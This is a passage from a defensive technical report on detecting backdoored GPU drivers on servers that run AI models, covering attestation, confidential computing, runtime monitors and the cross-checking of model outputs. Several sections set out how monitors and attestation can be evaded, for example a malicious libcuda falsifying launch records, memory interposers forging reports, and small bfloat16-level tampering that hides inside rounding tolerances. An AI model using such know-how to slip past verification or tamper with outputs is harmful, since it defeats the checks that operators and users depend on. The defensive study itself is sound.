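Two checks guard against driver replacement on the machine itself. *Secure Boot* starts with the motherboard's firmware, which runs only a boot loader with an accepted signature. The boot loader likewise checks the operating-system kernel. The kernel then loads only modules, including GPU drivers, that are signed with a key it accepts. With Secure Boot off, the kernel on many Linux machines loads unsigned modules and only logs a warning.

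Servers often compile part of NVIDIA's kernel module, nvidia.ko, themselves, so NVIDIA can't sign the result in advance. The server instead signs the module with its own key, which an administrator has to approve once at the console during start-up. If the private key stays on the server's disk, an intruder with administrator rights can use it to sign a malicious nvidia.ko, and Secure Boot will accept the module. Operators can avoid this by signing modules on a separate machine or by using modules already signed by their Linux distribution, such as those Ubuntu provides for NVIDIA's driver.

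Passing the kernel's signature check proves that a module had an accepted signature when the kernel loaded it. The check doesn't cover libcuda or ROCr, which the kernel treats as ordinary files. An attacker who can write to the kernel's memory, as in Quarkslab's demonstration, could also alter a correctly signed driver after the check. And an old NVIDIA driver with a known flaw still has a genuine signature, so an intruder could install it and exploit the flaw to get into the kernel.

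Comparing file hashes also covers the user-mode driver. Linux package managers can do this with one command, but they run on the suspect kernel and compare the files with a local database that an intruder with administrator rights can edit. A defender gets much better evidence by shutting the server down, reading its disk on a clean machine, and comparing the files with a package obtained and verified separately.

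The provider can compare libcuda directly with NVIDIA's release, because NVIDIA ships it as a finished file. A locally compiled nvidia.ko has no published hash, so the provider has to compile a reference copy from verified source on a clean machine, with the same compiler and for the same Linux kernel, and strip the signatures from both copies before comparing them. Comparing the servers with each other is easier but weaker. If one server out of 1,000 differs, the provider should investigate it, but if the attacker changed the shared system image, all 1,000 will match.

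A match proves only that the files on disk are the same as the reference files. Checking whether the machine was running those files requires *attestation*, a signed report of what is running, which another party checks.

The table shows which checks would expose a malicious driver that arrived by each route, if the operator applies them properly.

| Check | False package | Stolen key | Tampered build server | Malicious source code | File replaced on the server |
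|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package signature | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Public signing log | Yes, if servers require an entry | Yes, if the vendor watches the log | No | No | No |
| Build record | Yes | Yes, if the build service's key is safe | No | No, but it identifies the source | No |
| Reproducible build | Yes | Yes | Yes, if others repeat the build elsewhere | No | Only by supplying a reference hash |
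| Secure Boot with signed modules | Not if the server signs modules itself | No | No | No | Kernel-mode part only, if the signing key is elsewhere |
| File hashes, read on a clean machine | Yes, against a genuine package | Yes, against a genuine package | No | No | Yes |

When the provider unpacks NVIDIA's driver and builds it into a system image, NVIDIA's signatures and records don't cover the finished image either. An attacker who replaces the driver at that point gets the same result as the SolarWinds intruders did, on a smaller scale. The provider therefore needs a signature and a build record for its own image. Ideally, it would also build the same image independently on a second machine and compare the hashes before any of the 1,000 servers installs it.

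## Proving which driver and firmware are running

A provider can't shut down 1,000 servers every week to read their disks on a clean machine. Attestation lets the provider check what a running server has loaded, but the check has to be reliable even if the driver is compromised. The usual solution is to hash each piece of software before it runs and keep the hashes where that software can't rewrite them.

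### Measured boot and the TPM

*Measured boot* follows the same start-up chain as Secure Boot, from the motherboard's firmware to the kernel and its modules. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash to a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small security chip. This creates a record for someone else to check, but unlike Secure Boot, it doesn't block anything.

The TPM keeps the record in a few registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only *extend* one, which replaces the old value $r_{\text{old}}$ with a hash of that value joined to the new measurement $m$:

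$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

If the kernel extends a register with the hash of a malicious nvidia.ko before running it, that hash is already part of the register when the driver starts. The driver can extend the register again, but to match the register value of an honest server, it would have to find an $m$ that produces exactly that value. With a 256-bit hash, that would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

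A check from another machine then works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the server a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
2. The TPM signs the registers and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server sends the signed values along with a log of the individual hashes.
4. The verifier recomputes the registers from the log. If they agree with the signed values, it compares each hash in the log with a list of expected ones.

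The log can sit in ordinary memory, because an edited log won't reproduce the signed registers.

The expected values are often hard to obtain. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight TPM registers that its systems report, but gives reference values only for the two that cover the platform firmware and the Secure Boot policy, and not for the one that covers boot loaders. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes only values that are the same on every machine and in every configuration. The provider would have to work out the others itself, perhaps by starting one clean server and recording its registers. None of the eight registers normally records a GPU driver that the kernel loads from disk after start-up.

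### Measuring the driver's files with IMA

On Linux, the kernel's *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA) can add those files to the record. With a suitable policy, it hashes programs, shared libraries, kernel modules and firmware files when the system first uses them, and extends another TPM register with each hash. Most Linux distributions include IMA, but an administrator usually has to turn this measurement on.

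On a CUDA server, IMA could record nvidia.ko, the GPU firmware that nvidia.ko loads, libcuda and the PTX compiler. On a ROCm server, it could record amdgpu, if that is a separate module, and the copy of ROCr in each container. The verifier then needs an expected hash for each copy. This is manageable if the clinic always runs the same container, but a provider whose customers bring their own containers won't know most of the expected hashes.

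IMA can also miss GPU kernels, because the CPU handles them as data rather than as programs. If a kernel's machine code comes inside a library file, the hash of the library covers it. But if the driver compiles the kernel from PTX and caches the result in a user's home directory, IMA's standard rules will generally skip it.

An alternative is to put the whole system on a read-only disk and protect it with *dm-verity*, a Linux feature that checks each block of the disk against a tree of hashes. An 8 GiB disk has 2,097,152 blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each block of the tree holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the levels of the tree have

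$$\frac{2{,}097{,}152}{128} = 16{,}384, \qquad \frac{16{,}384}{128} = 128, \qquad \frac{128}{128} = 1$$

blocks. A single hash of that last block, the *root hash*, stands for the entire disk, including nvidia.ko and libcuda. If the boot loader measures the root hash, the verifier can check one value instead of thousands. The price is that every driver update needs a new disk image.

Both methods check files, but a driver can change after the check. When Zhu and colleagues patched NVIDIA's driver in memory in 2017, the file on disk stayed the same, so a hash from load time would still have matched. A new TPM report wouldn't reveal the patch, because IMA doesn't hash the driver's memory. Attestation is more useful when combined with regular reboots, which clear such a patch. Detecting the patch while the server runs requires some form of runtime monitoring.

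A malicious driver that was on disk from the beginning is easier to detect, because IMA records its hash before it can run. But once loaded, the driver runs in the same kernel as IMA and can interfere with later measurements. If the log contains an unknown nvidia.ko, the verifier should distrust every entry after it.

### How an NVIDIA GPU identifies itself

The TPM's record covers software that the CPU loads. The GPU has its own processors and firmware, and recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can sign a report about those. NVIDIA has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the rest for the H100 from NVIDIA's patents, its open kernel modules and their own recordings of the traffic between driver and GPU. In outline:

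1. NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on each chip. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, adds that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the key during manufacture.
2. When the GPU starts, the kernel-mode driver passes it several firmware images. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each before running it.
3. The GPU combines its secret with hashes of particular firmware to derive an *attestation key*, and signs a certificate for that key with the fused one.
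4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
5. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
6. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report (the VBIOS is the start-up firmware stored on the card) and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for both.
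7. If every relevant measurement matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The driver carries the messages in these steps and supplies three of the five certificates. Gu and colleagues explain that the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false chain. The driver also can't forge the report, because it doesn't have the attestation key. At worst, it can prevent attestation from succeeding.

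Some details are uncertain, including which processor inside the GPU handles attestation. NVIDIA's engineers give a different answer from the one in its patents. Gu and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

A measurement mismatch doesn't always mean an attack. H100-generation GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise this repair, so a healthy GPU can fail attestation.

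### What the "driver" measurements cover

The attestation report does not contain a hash of nvidia.ko. A reader could easily conclude that it does, because the reference values come in two files, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver, and Nertney's white paper describes attestation as a way to challenge the GPU and "its associated driver, firmware, and microcode".

The best evidence that a modified kernel driver can pass NVIDIA's attestation comes from *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A user had compiled and loaded a modified kernel module for another purpose and was surprised that the GPU still passed the check against the driver's reference values. According to the reply, the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and attestation "does not check the kernel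 driver directly".

That evidence is one user's test and an unsigned reply, but the documented formats are consistent with it. Gu and colleagues write that the report includes the GPU driver as an identifier, separate from the hashes. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields of a verification result, gives the driver version as a text string such as "550.90.07". A backdoored copy of that version could load NVIDIA's genuine firmware and produce the same string.

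| Component | How it appears in the GPU's report | Would a backdoor there cause a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Hashes | Yes, if it changes a measured part |
| Firmware that nvidia.ko loads onto the GPU | Hashes, under the name "driver" | Yes, if it changes a measured part |
| nvidia.ko itself, which runs on the CPU | A version number | No |
| libcuda and the PTX compiler | Not measured | No |
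| The model's GPU kernels and weights | Not measured | No |

Even for the firmware, outsiders can't tell exactly what each hash covers. The example file in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* names its entries "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on. A match shows the operator that the measured state is one NVIDIA expects, but not what that state consists of.

A valid GPU report still rules out a counterfeit GPU and makes it much harder to hide changes to the firmware, the part of the system that host software is least able to inspect. But it provides little evidence about whether a backdoored driver lowered the clinic's score for "urgent". The forum user correctly concluded that something on the CPU side, such as IMA or dm-verity, has to measure the kernel driver.

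### Confidential computing and the driver it trusts

NVIDIA built GPU attestation mainly for *confidential computing*, which protects a customer's work from the owner of the machine. The customer's software runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Red Hat (2026) lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as the NVIDIA GPU generations that can join such a virtual machine.

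In this mode the GPU blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and from nearly all of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register protection by having the host read all 4,194,304 positions in one of the H100's address ranges. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code. They couldn't determine what most of the 1,042 do and asked NVIDIA to explain.

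Data still has to cross the connection between CPU and GPU, so both ends encrypt it. In 2023 encryption limited these transfers to about 4 GB per second on an H100. At that rate, a model with 16 GB of weights takes at least four seconds to load. Computation inside the GPU runs at full speed.

This defeats one of the attacks on the clinic. If an intruder replaces the GPU driver in the provider's host image, the new driver can't get into the clinic's virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies that in the company's design for confidential containers, the driver exists only inside the protected virtual machine, not on the host.

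The protection against the host has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its requests to the GPU's system processor but leaves the request queue's metadata readable and writable. A malicious host might therefore repeat, reorder or drop requests, although it can't rewrite them. Because libcuda is closed source, they couldn't determine how the protection works for ordinary CUDA launches, which matter most here. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

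A malicious driver inside the clinic's own virtual machine is a different matter, because it holds the keys. When the GPU starts, nvidia.ko and the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive all the keys for their communication. On an H100 there are 44:

$$6 \text{ (system processor)} + 6 \text{ (security processor)} + 32 \text{ (copy engines)} = 44.$$

libcuda receives the ones meant for user-mode work. Some of the keys serve to sign commands, so that the GPU can reject any that the host has altered. For a command $c$ and key $k$, the driver attaches a tag

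$$t = \text{HMAC}(k, c),$$

which nobody without $k$ can compute. But a backdoored driver can replace $c$ with $c'$ and attach $\text{HMAC}(k, c')$, and the GPU will accept it. The tag shows that the command came from someone with the key. It can't show that the command matches what the application asked for.

NVIDIA states that confidential computing doesn't protect against threats within the confidential virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues write that compromising that machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Wang and Oswald found that most protected GPU designs rely on a protected environment on the CPU to shield the driver from attack. This shielding doesn't help if the driver was already malicious when it was delivered.

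### Measuring the virtual machine's image

Attestation can exclude a substituted driver if it covers the virtual machine's image as well as the GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* rightly requires any component with access to unencrypted weights, prompts or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary, and the driver has that access.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how to enforce this by withholding the key to the model. For the clinic, it would work like this:

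1. The clinic builds an image that contains the driver, registers the image's hash with a *key broker* outside the provider's control, and encrypts its model's weights.
2. When the virtual machine starts, an agent inside it collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to the broker.
3. An attestation service compares the evidence with the registered values. It can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA's own verification service.
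4. If everything matches, the broker releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

If someone at the provider swaps in a backdoored nvidia.ko before the machine starts, the image's hash changes and the broker withholds the key. The model never runs, even if the clinic doesn't notice the swap. NVIDIA's configuration template requires operators to test this case by starting a modified image and confirming that it fails.

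Whether it fails depends on what the CPU's signed evidence covers. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes two kinds of report. One comes from AMD's security processor and covers the hardware and firmware. The other comes from a virtual TPM, software that Google manages, and covers the boot loader and the integrity of the kernel. Neither description mentions a driver file on the virtual machine's disk. To include that file, the operator has to put the dm-verity root hash, which covers every block of the disk, in the kernel's start-up settings and ensure that the signed evidence covers both the kernel and those settings. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists a *unified kernel image* among its launch files. This image packs the kernel and usually its start-up settings into one file, which makes it simpler to cover both with the signed evidence.

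NVIDIA's template treats the protected virtual machine's image and the customer's container image as separate items, with a hash for the first and a hash and signature for the second. An operator therefore has to know which image supplies libcuda and make sure the key-release policy covers that image.

The method also shifts trust to whoever registers the hash. If the clinic installs a driver that is already malicious and then registers the image, every later check will match. Package signatures and independent builds have to rule this out beforehand. The clinic may not build the image itself, since NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the guest image's start-up software and the measurement tools to a "CC software provider", which can be another company.

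The image's hash also doesn't reflect changes made after the machine starts. NVIDIA's templates reduce that risk by removing remote login and administrator shells from the image. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* calls a confidential virtual machine by itself "insufficient" to protect a model, and adds measured boot, attestation at run time and tighter control of networks and storage.

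### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD's support for confidential computing is strongest in its server CPUs, which can run confidential virtual machines using a feature called SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues used one of these CPUs to host their H100s. AMD has also specified an extension, SEV-TIO, that lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and then give it direct access to protected memory, provided the device supports the same protocol.

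AMD advertises firmware verification, hardware integrity checks and encrypted communication between GPUs for its 2025 Instinct MI350 series. These features help protect against altered firmware and eavesdropping, but they don't measure amdgpu or ROCr, which run on the CPU. An operator who wants confidential computing on Instinct should ask AMD to confirm in writing which combinations of GPU model, firmware and CPU support it, and what the signed report contains.

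Measuring the driver on the CPU side is easier with AMD. Many customers run the same copy of amdgpu from their Linux distribution, so anyone can look up its hash. The clinic can also compile ROCr from source for its own image, so it knows the expected hash in advance.

### Designs that trust the driver less

Researchers have tried to remove the driver from the trusted computing base instead of measuring it. The four best-known attempts differ in which parts of the driver they remove.

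*Graviton*, from Microsoft researchers in 2018, changes the GPU's command processor. The kernel-mode driver still requests memory mappings, but the command processor keeps its own record of which application owns which memory and rejects any mapping that would break the separation. The application encrypts and signs its commands so that the kernel-mode driver can't alter them in transit. However, Graviton trusts the library that encrypts the commands, which plays the role of libcuda.

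*HIX* (2019) changes the connection between the CPU and GPU, but not the GPU itself, so that only one protected program can control the GPU. That program contains the driver, so HIX protects the driver from a malicious operating system, but it would also protect a backdoor inside the driver. Gu and colleagues say that HIX doesn't defend against hardware attacks on the connection or on GPU memory.

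*SAGE* (2023) needs no new GPU hardware. A small checking program on the GPU computes a checksum of its own code from a random challenge, while a protected program on the CPU times it. The researchers tuned the checking program so tightly that extra instructions for faking the answer would slow it measurably. After passing, the checking program can hash other GPU kernels on the GPU itself, out of the driver's reach, which catches a `vadd` that subtracts instead of adding. *WarpGuard* notes that such a check applies only when the code loads and does not guarantee what happens while it runs. Like any hash of the code, the check also misses altered launch parameters.

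*Honeycomb* (2023) allows a GPU kernel to run only if an analysis of its machine code shows that it stays within its permitted memory. Small monitoring programs then control access to the GPU, so neither the operating system nor the driver has to be trusted. The analysis checks only memory access, so on its own it would accept a kernel that subtracts instead of adding, because the kernel still uses the same addresses.

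| Design | What still has to be trustworthy | Measured cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | The GPU and its modified command processor; the protected application and its GPU library | 17–33% slower | NVIDIA GPUs, with the new hardware features emulated |
| HIX | The CPU, the modified connection, the GPU and the driver | 26% slower on average | A real GPU in an emulated machine |
| SAGE | The GPU hardware, the CPU's protected program and the timing | Mostly a one-off check before the work starts | An unmodified NVIDIA A100 |
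| Honeycomb | The CPU and GPU, the code analyser and the monitors | About 2% slower on two language models | An unmodified AMD RX 6900 XT |

The overheads aren't directly comparable, because each team used different programs and hardware. All four systems are research prototypes, and none appears to be in commercial use. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as the first commercial one. It trusts the driver and protects it from the host, which is easier and lets existing CUDA programs run unchanged. SAGE and Honeycomb are the more interesting precedents for a defender worried about driver backdoors, because they ran on GPUs already on sale.

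### Physical attacks on attestation

Every report described so far depends on a secret key and on hardware that measures correctly. Several attacks on the CPU side have undermined the key's secrecy or the measurements with cheap equipment, but all of them require physical access to the server's memory modules.

*BadRAM*, disclosed in December 2024 and presented in 2025, altered the small chip that reports a memory module's size. Two different addresses then led to the same memory, so a malicious host could overwrite data it wasn't supposed to reach, including the launch measurement of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The equipment cost about $10. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory configuration at start-up.

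*Battering RAM* got around that fix in autumn 2025 with a $50 circuit board, called an *interposer*, placed between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. The board behaved normally during the start-up check, then began redirecting addresses. On AMD systems, the researchers could make a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation. In the clinic's case, a broker would then release the model's key to an image with a malicious driver.

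*TEE.fail*, from October 2025, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000. The CPU encrypts the same data at the same address identically every time. The researchers recovered Intel's attestation keys by watching the encrypted traffic while a processor signed something, and could then forge reports for machines with no protection. They also showed that this undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, because customers rely on the CPU's report to know that the software communicating with the GPU is in a protected virtual machine.

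AMD and Intel responded to the two interposer attacks by saying that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. Nertney's 2023 white paper for NVIDIA lists as a goal that interposers on connections such as PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". But in its current documentation for confidential containers, NVIDIA treats most physical attacks as out of scope and tells operators to keep the servers in physically secure data centres.

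The GPU's own memory is harder to attack this way. It isn't encrypted, but it sits in the same package as the chip, so there is no socket for an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

Attackers don't always need physical access. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications since 2022 on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, and a malicious host could exploit many of these flaws through software alone. Firmware and microcode updates can fix many of them, so a verifier should reject reports from machines with outdated versions.

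The physical attacks matter more if the clinic is worried about the provider's own staff, who are among the people confidential computing is supposed to guard against. A technician at the provider can plug a circuit board into a memory socket, but an intruder who has got hold of the provider's driver image over the internet can't. The clinic can't check for an interposer remotely, so it has to rely on the provider's locks, cameras and hiring to prevent this.

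## Checking GPU work during and after execution

Attestation can't help the clinic if the driver was already malicious when the clinic registered the image's hash. The clinic then has to check the work itself, either by monitoring kernel launches as they happen or by recomputing some results afterwards. A monitor can raise an alarm within moments, but it usually gets its information about the GPU through the driver, which could falsify it. Recomputing on a second computer avoids this problem but introduces others, mostly rounding differences and cost.

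### Matching each launch to a policy

*WarpGuard* attaches a policy to each *launch site*, a place in the CPU program that launches a GPU kernel. The policy lists the hashes of the GPU kernels that may run there and the permitted grid and block sizes. The defender prepares the policy in advance from a verified copy of the program. For the vector addition, the policy at the only launch site would permit only the hash of `vadd`, a grid of 4,096 blocks and a block size of 256 threads.

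When the program runs:

1. A hook in the CPU program records which launch site is about to launch something.
2. A tool based on NVBit intercepts the launch, hashes the GPU kernel's instructions and reads the grid and block sizes.
3. The tool sends all of this to a separate verifier, which compares it with the site's policy.
4. As the GPU kernel runs, extra instructions record its path through the code, and the verifier checks that the code allows every jump.

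The link between hash and launch site is what exposes the substitution of one unmodified GPU kernel for another.

The researchers tested a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They reproduced an attack in which an out-of-range write inside a GPU kernel overwrites a return address, making the kernel jump to a function that adds 10 instead of 1. The verifier flagged the forbidden jump. They argue, but did not test, that the design would also work against altered code, substituted GPU kernels and changed launch sizes. The prototype prints a list of launches that a person has to compare with the policies. This would be impractical for a language model with nearly 300 matrix multiplications per token, so the comparison needs automating.

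The prototype's hash also looks weak. It covers each instruction's position and operation but apparently not its registers or constants, although the paper elsewhere describes the hash as covering all instruction bytes. It also uses FNV-1a, which isn't meant to resist deliberate forgery. A cryptographic hash of the full machine code would fix both problems.

Full tracing made eight image-processing models run 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to 1.9 to 6.9 times. Much of the slowdown comes from the instrumentation tools, which slow a program considerably even when they record nothing. Checking launches without tracing the path through each GPU kernel would presumably slow programs less, but the researchers give no separate figure.

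A language model would also need looser policies than `vadd`. Its grid sizes change with the number of tokens the server processes at once, so each policy would need a formula or a range, and an attacker could change the grid size within a range without violating the policy.

The larger limitation is that *WarpGuard* trusts the operating system, the driver and the CUDA software. Its tool records a launch as it enters libcuda. A malicious libcuda could accept a request for 4,096 blocks and then write a launch descriptor with 2,048. The verifier's record would still contain 4,096, so the verifier would find no mismatch.

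### Comparing performance counters

*ShadowScope* checks a computation's side effects using GPU performance counters, which track events such as executed instructions and memory reads. It records the counts during trusted runs and compares them with counts from later runs. It runs small marker kernels before and after each real kernel to show where the real kernel starts and ends. The software raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

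The average results on two NVIDIA GPUs were:

| Attack | GPU | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow that redirects a GPU kernel | V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping a layer of a neural network | V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

Even a 2% false alarm rate means about 20 false alarms in 1,000 untampered runs. The rate is higher for short GPU kernels because the counters yield too few readings. One sorting program, with fewer than 20 readings per kernel, had a 25% false alarm rate.

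All four attacks change how much work the GPU does or how it uses memory, but a driver backdoor doesn't have to do either. If `vadd` subtracted instead of adding, it would execute the same number of instructions and read the same addresses, so these counters would probably match those from a correct run.

The same researchers designed a hardware version that makes the comparison inside the GPU. In a simulation of a GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010, the average slowdown was 4.6%, but it was 9.2% for one of the two neural networks they tried. The software version depends on the driver because it reads its counters through CUPTI. The hardware version depends on the driver less, but it keeps its reference values in ordinary GPU memory and notifies the CPU through the driver, so a malicious driver could replace those values and suppress the alarm.

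### Capturing commands at the doorbell

*WarpGuard* records the inputs to libcuda, whereas Yan and colleagues captured its output, using the modified nvidia.ko that pauses libcuda at each doorbell write. This driver gives libcuda an ordinary page of memory in place of the doorbell register and sets a *watchpoint* on that page. A watchpoint is a CPU feature that interrupts a program when it writes to a chosen address. During the pause, the driver uses the channel number that libcuda wrote to find the queue, follows the newest entry to the pushbuffer and decodes the commands. It then writes the number to the real doorbell. libcuda stays paused throughout, so it can't change the commands while the driver is reading them.

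Together, the two methods could check libcuda by comparing the launch an application requested with the descriptor captured afterward. If the application asked for 4,096 blocks and the descriptor contains 2,048, something in between changed the launch. Nobody appears to have built such a check, but it looks feasible for ordinary launches, since Finn found the block count in the descriptor as a plain number. Checking CUDA Graphs would be much harder because NVIDIA doesn't document many of the commands.

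Yan and colleagues built a tool for studying performance and tried it on a single A40. It needs a patched Linux kernel and a modified driver. As a security check, it would work only against a backdoor in libcuda, because nvidia.ko does the capturing and a backdoor there could falsify the capture or change the commands afterwards. This still usefully reduces what the operator has to trust, because nvidia.ko has an open version and libcuda doesn't. But the capture contains only commands, so it wouldn't reveal a driver that waits for the correct result and then changes it.

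### Choosing a second system

A defender can detect an altered result by running the same input on a second system and comparing the outputs, as long as the second system doesn't make the same alteration. This works even if the driver falsifies records of its work, and the defender doesn't need to know which layer caused the alteration. Fast16 defeated this kind of check by infecting nearby machines. A driver image shared by both systems would also defeat it, so the second system needs at least a different driver build.

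Unfortunately, the more the two systems differ, the less exactly their honest answers agree:

| Second system | What it shares with the first | Agreement between honest results |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU model, same driver image | Everything, including any backdoor | Identical, with deterministic software |
| Same GPU model, different driver build | The vendor, and possibly an older backdoor | Should be identical if the GPU kernels' machine code is the same |
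| Different NVIDIA GPU, different driver build | The vendor | Small rounding differences |
| Another vendor's GPU | Almost no driver code | Small rounding differences, occasionally larger ones |

Even one machine can produce different results from the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large language model and got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the highest-scoring token. The number of requests a server is processing can change the order of additions in a GPU kernel, and therefore the rounding. The company showed that fixing the order of additions removes much of this variation when the hardware and software stay the same.

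*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that uses such GPU kernels. Its outputs matched bit for bit in every test between machines with the same type of GPU, and in no test between an A100 and an H100. To make outputs match, the system also fixes the CUDA and driver versions. That would be the wrong choice for detecting driver backdoors, because every machine could then have the same one.

A better compromise is to change only the driver, for example to a release from before the suspect update, and keep the GPU model, libraries and machine code the same. Rounding happens in the GPU kernels, so two drivers without backdoors should produce identical results. The exception is a kernel that the driver compiles from PTX, because two driver versions may compile it differently.

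That comparison can't catch a backdoor that has been in NVIDIA's drivers for years. A check on an AMD GPU probably could, but it needs a tolerance. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) reports a study that ran 87,840 model variants on hardware from five vendors. Outputs agreed with those from an NVIDIA H200 for 99.8% of the models on an AMD MI300X, 99.6% on an Intel accelerator and 85.9% on an Apple M4 Pro. So about one model in 500 disagreed on AMD's hardware without any backdoor, in some cases because of faulty software.

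Comparing whole replies word for word would fail far more often, because one different token changes everything after it. According to Veit, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 set-ups that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Outputs diverged on 96.6% of the test questions with the 16-bit format bfloat16, and on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

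### Comparing answers within a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues' method avoids the problem of diverging replies. The verifier gives its own copy of the model the prompt together with the finished reply. The model processes the whole text in one pass, often at three to five times the speed of writing it. At each position the verifier uses the original random seed to work out which token it would have chosen, and measures how far the actual token falls short:

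$$\text{gap} = \text{score of the verifier's choice} - \text{score of the actual token}.$$

An early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always continues from the text that the first system wrote.

In the clinic's draft reply, the model scored "today" at 4.0 and "tomorrow" at 3.9. If a driver made the model write "tomorrow", rounding might also explain the change, because the scores differ by only 0.1. Rounding would be a very unlikely explanation if the correct scores had been 9.0 and 3.9, a gap of 5.1.

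The researchers designed the method to catch providers who secretly run a cheaper version of a model. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and measured detection at a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest systems. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect weights reduced to 4 bits or a wrong random seed. Storing intermediate results in 8 bits is a subtler change, and detecting it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

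One experiment came closer to a driver backdoor by altering the software to pick at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The verifier could detect this in Llama 3.1 8B. In the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the change when the honest baseline included both A100 and H200 GPUs, because ordinary variation masked it. The 1% change became detectable again when both sides used the same set-up, or when the scoring method gave more weight to rare, large gaps. A defender looking for selective alterations should therefore examine the largest gaps as well as the average. However, the experiment altered one token in 100, and a backdoor would not need to act nearly that often.

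The same paper describes a more sensitive method in which the first system also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. This method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But a driver that changed only the final multiplication, as in the clinic's case, would leave those earlier values unchanged, so the fingerprint would match.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set a separate tolerance for each operation in a model. If two systems' final outputs differ too much, their protocol divides the computation into parts, finds the first part whose results disagree, and divides that part again. With 4,096 operations and eight parts per round, it takes

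$$\log_8 4{,}096 = 4$$

rounds to reach a single operation, which the verifier can recompute from inputs that both sides accept. False intermediate values wouldn't save a malicious driver. The recorded steps have to lead from the real input to the altered output, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The researchers measured how much honest results varied across four NVIDIA GPU models and used this to set tolerances 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical worst case. They then searched for changes that would pass every check but still alter a model's answer. None succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when these were tripled, and there were no false alarms. With the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of the attacks on one language model succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the experiments used 32-bit numbers, and bfloat16 would require much looser tolerances.

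Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A driver that moved a score by one or two such steps would be hard to distinguish from rounding, and it could still reverse a near-tie. Changes this small would mostly do damage in cases that were already close.

An attacker could still push every close case in the same direction, whereas rounding errors should roughly balance out. Suppose the two systems disagree on 20 of the clinic's messages, and the first system chose "routine" for all 20. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of that would be $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. The two types of GPU might have a consistent rounding difference that favours one answer, so the clinic should rerun those 20 messages on the first type of GPU with a clean driver. If the answers change to "urgent", the original driver is the most likely cause.

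### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Repeating a large matrix multiplication just to verify it is wasteful. *Freivalds' check* is a much cheaper test of whether a matrix $C$ really equals $AB$. The verifier chooses a vector $r$ whose entries are random zeros and ones, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

The check only multiplies matrices by vectors. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one round takes about 50 million multiply-and-add steps, compared with about 69 billion for the full matrix multiplication.

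Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose a driver changes the 22 to 21 and returns the result as $C$. There are four possible vectors:

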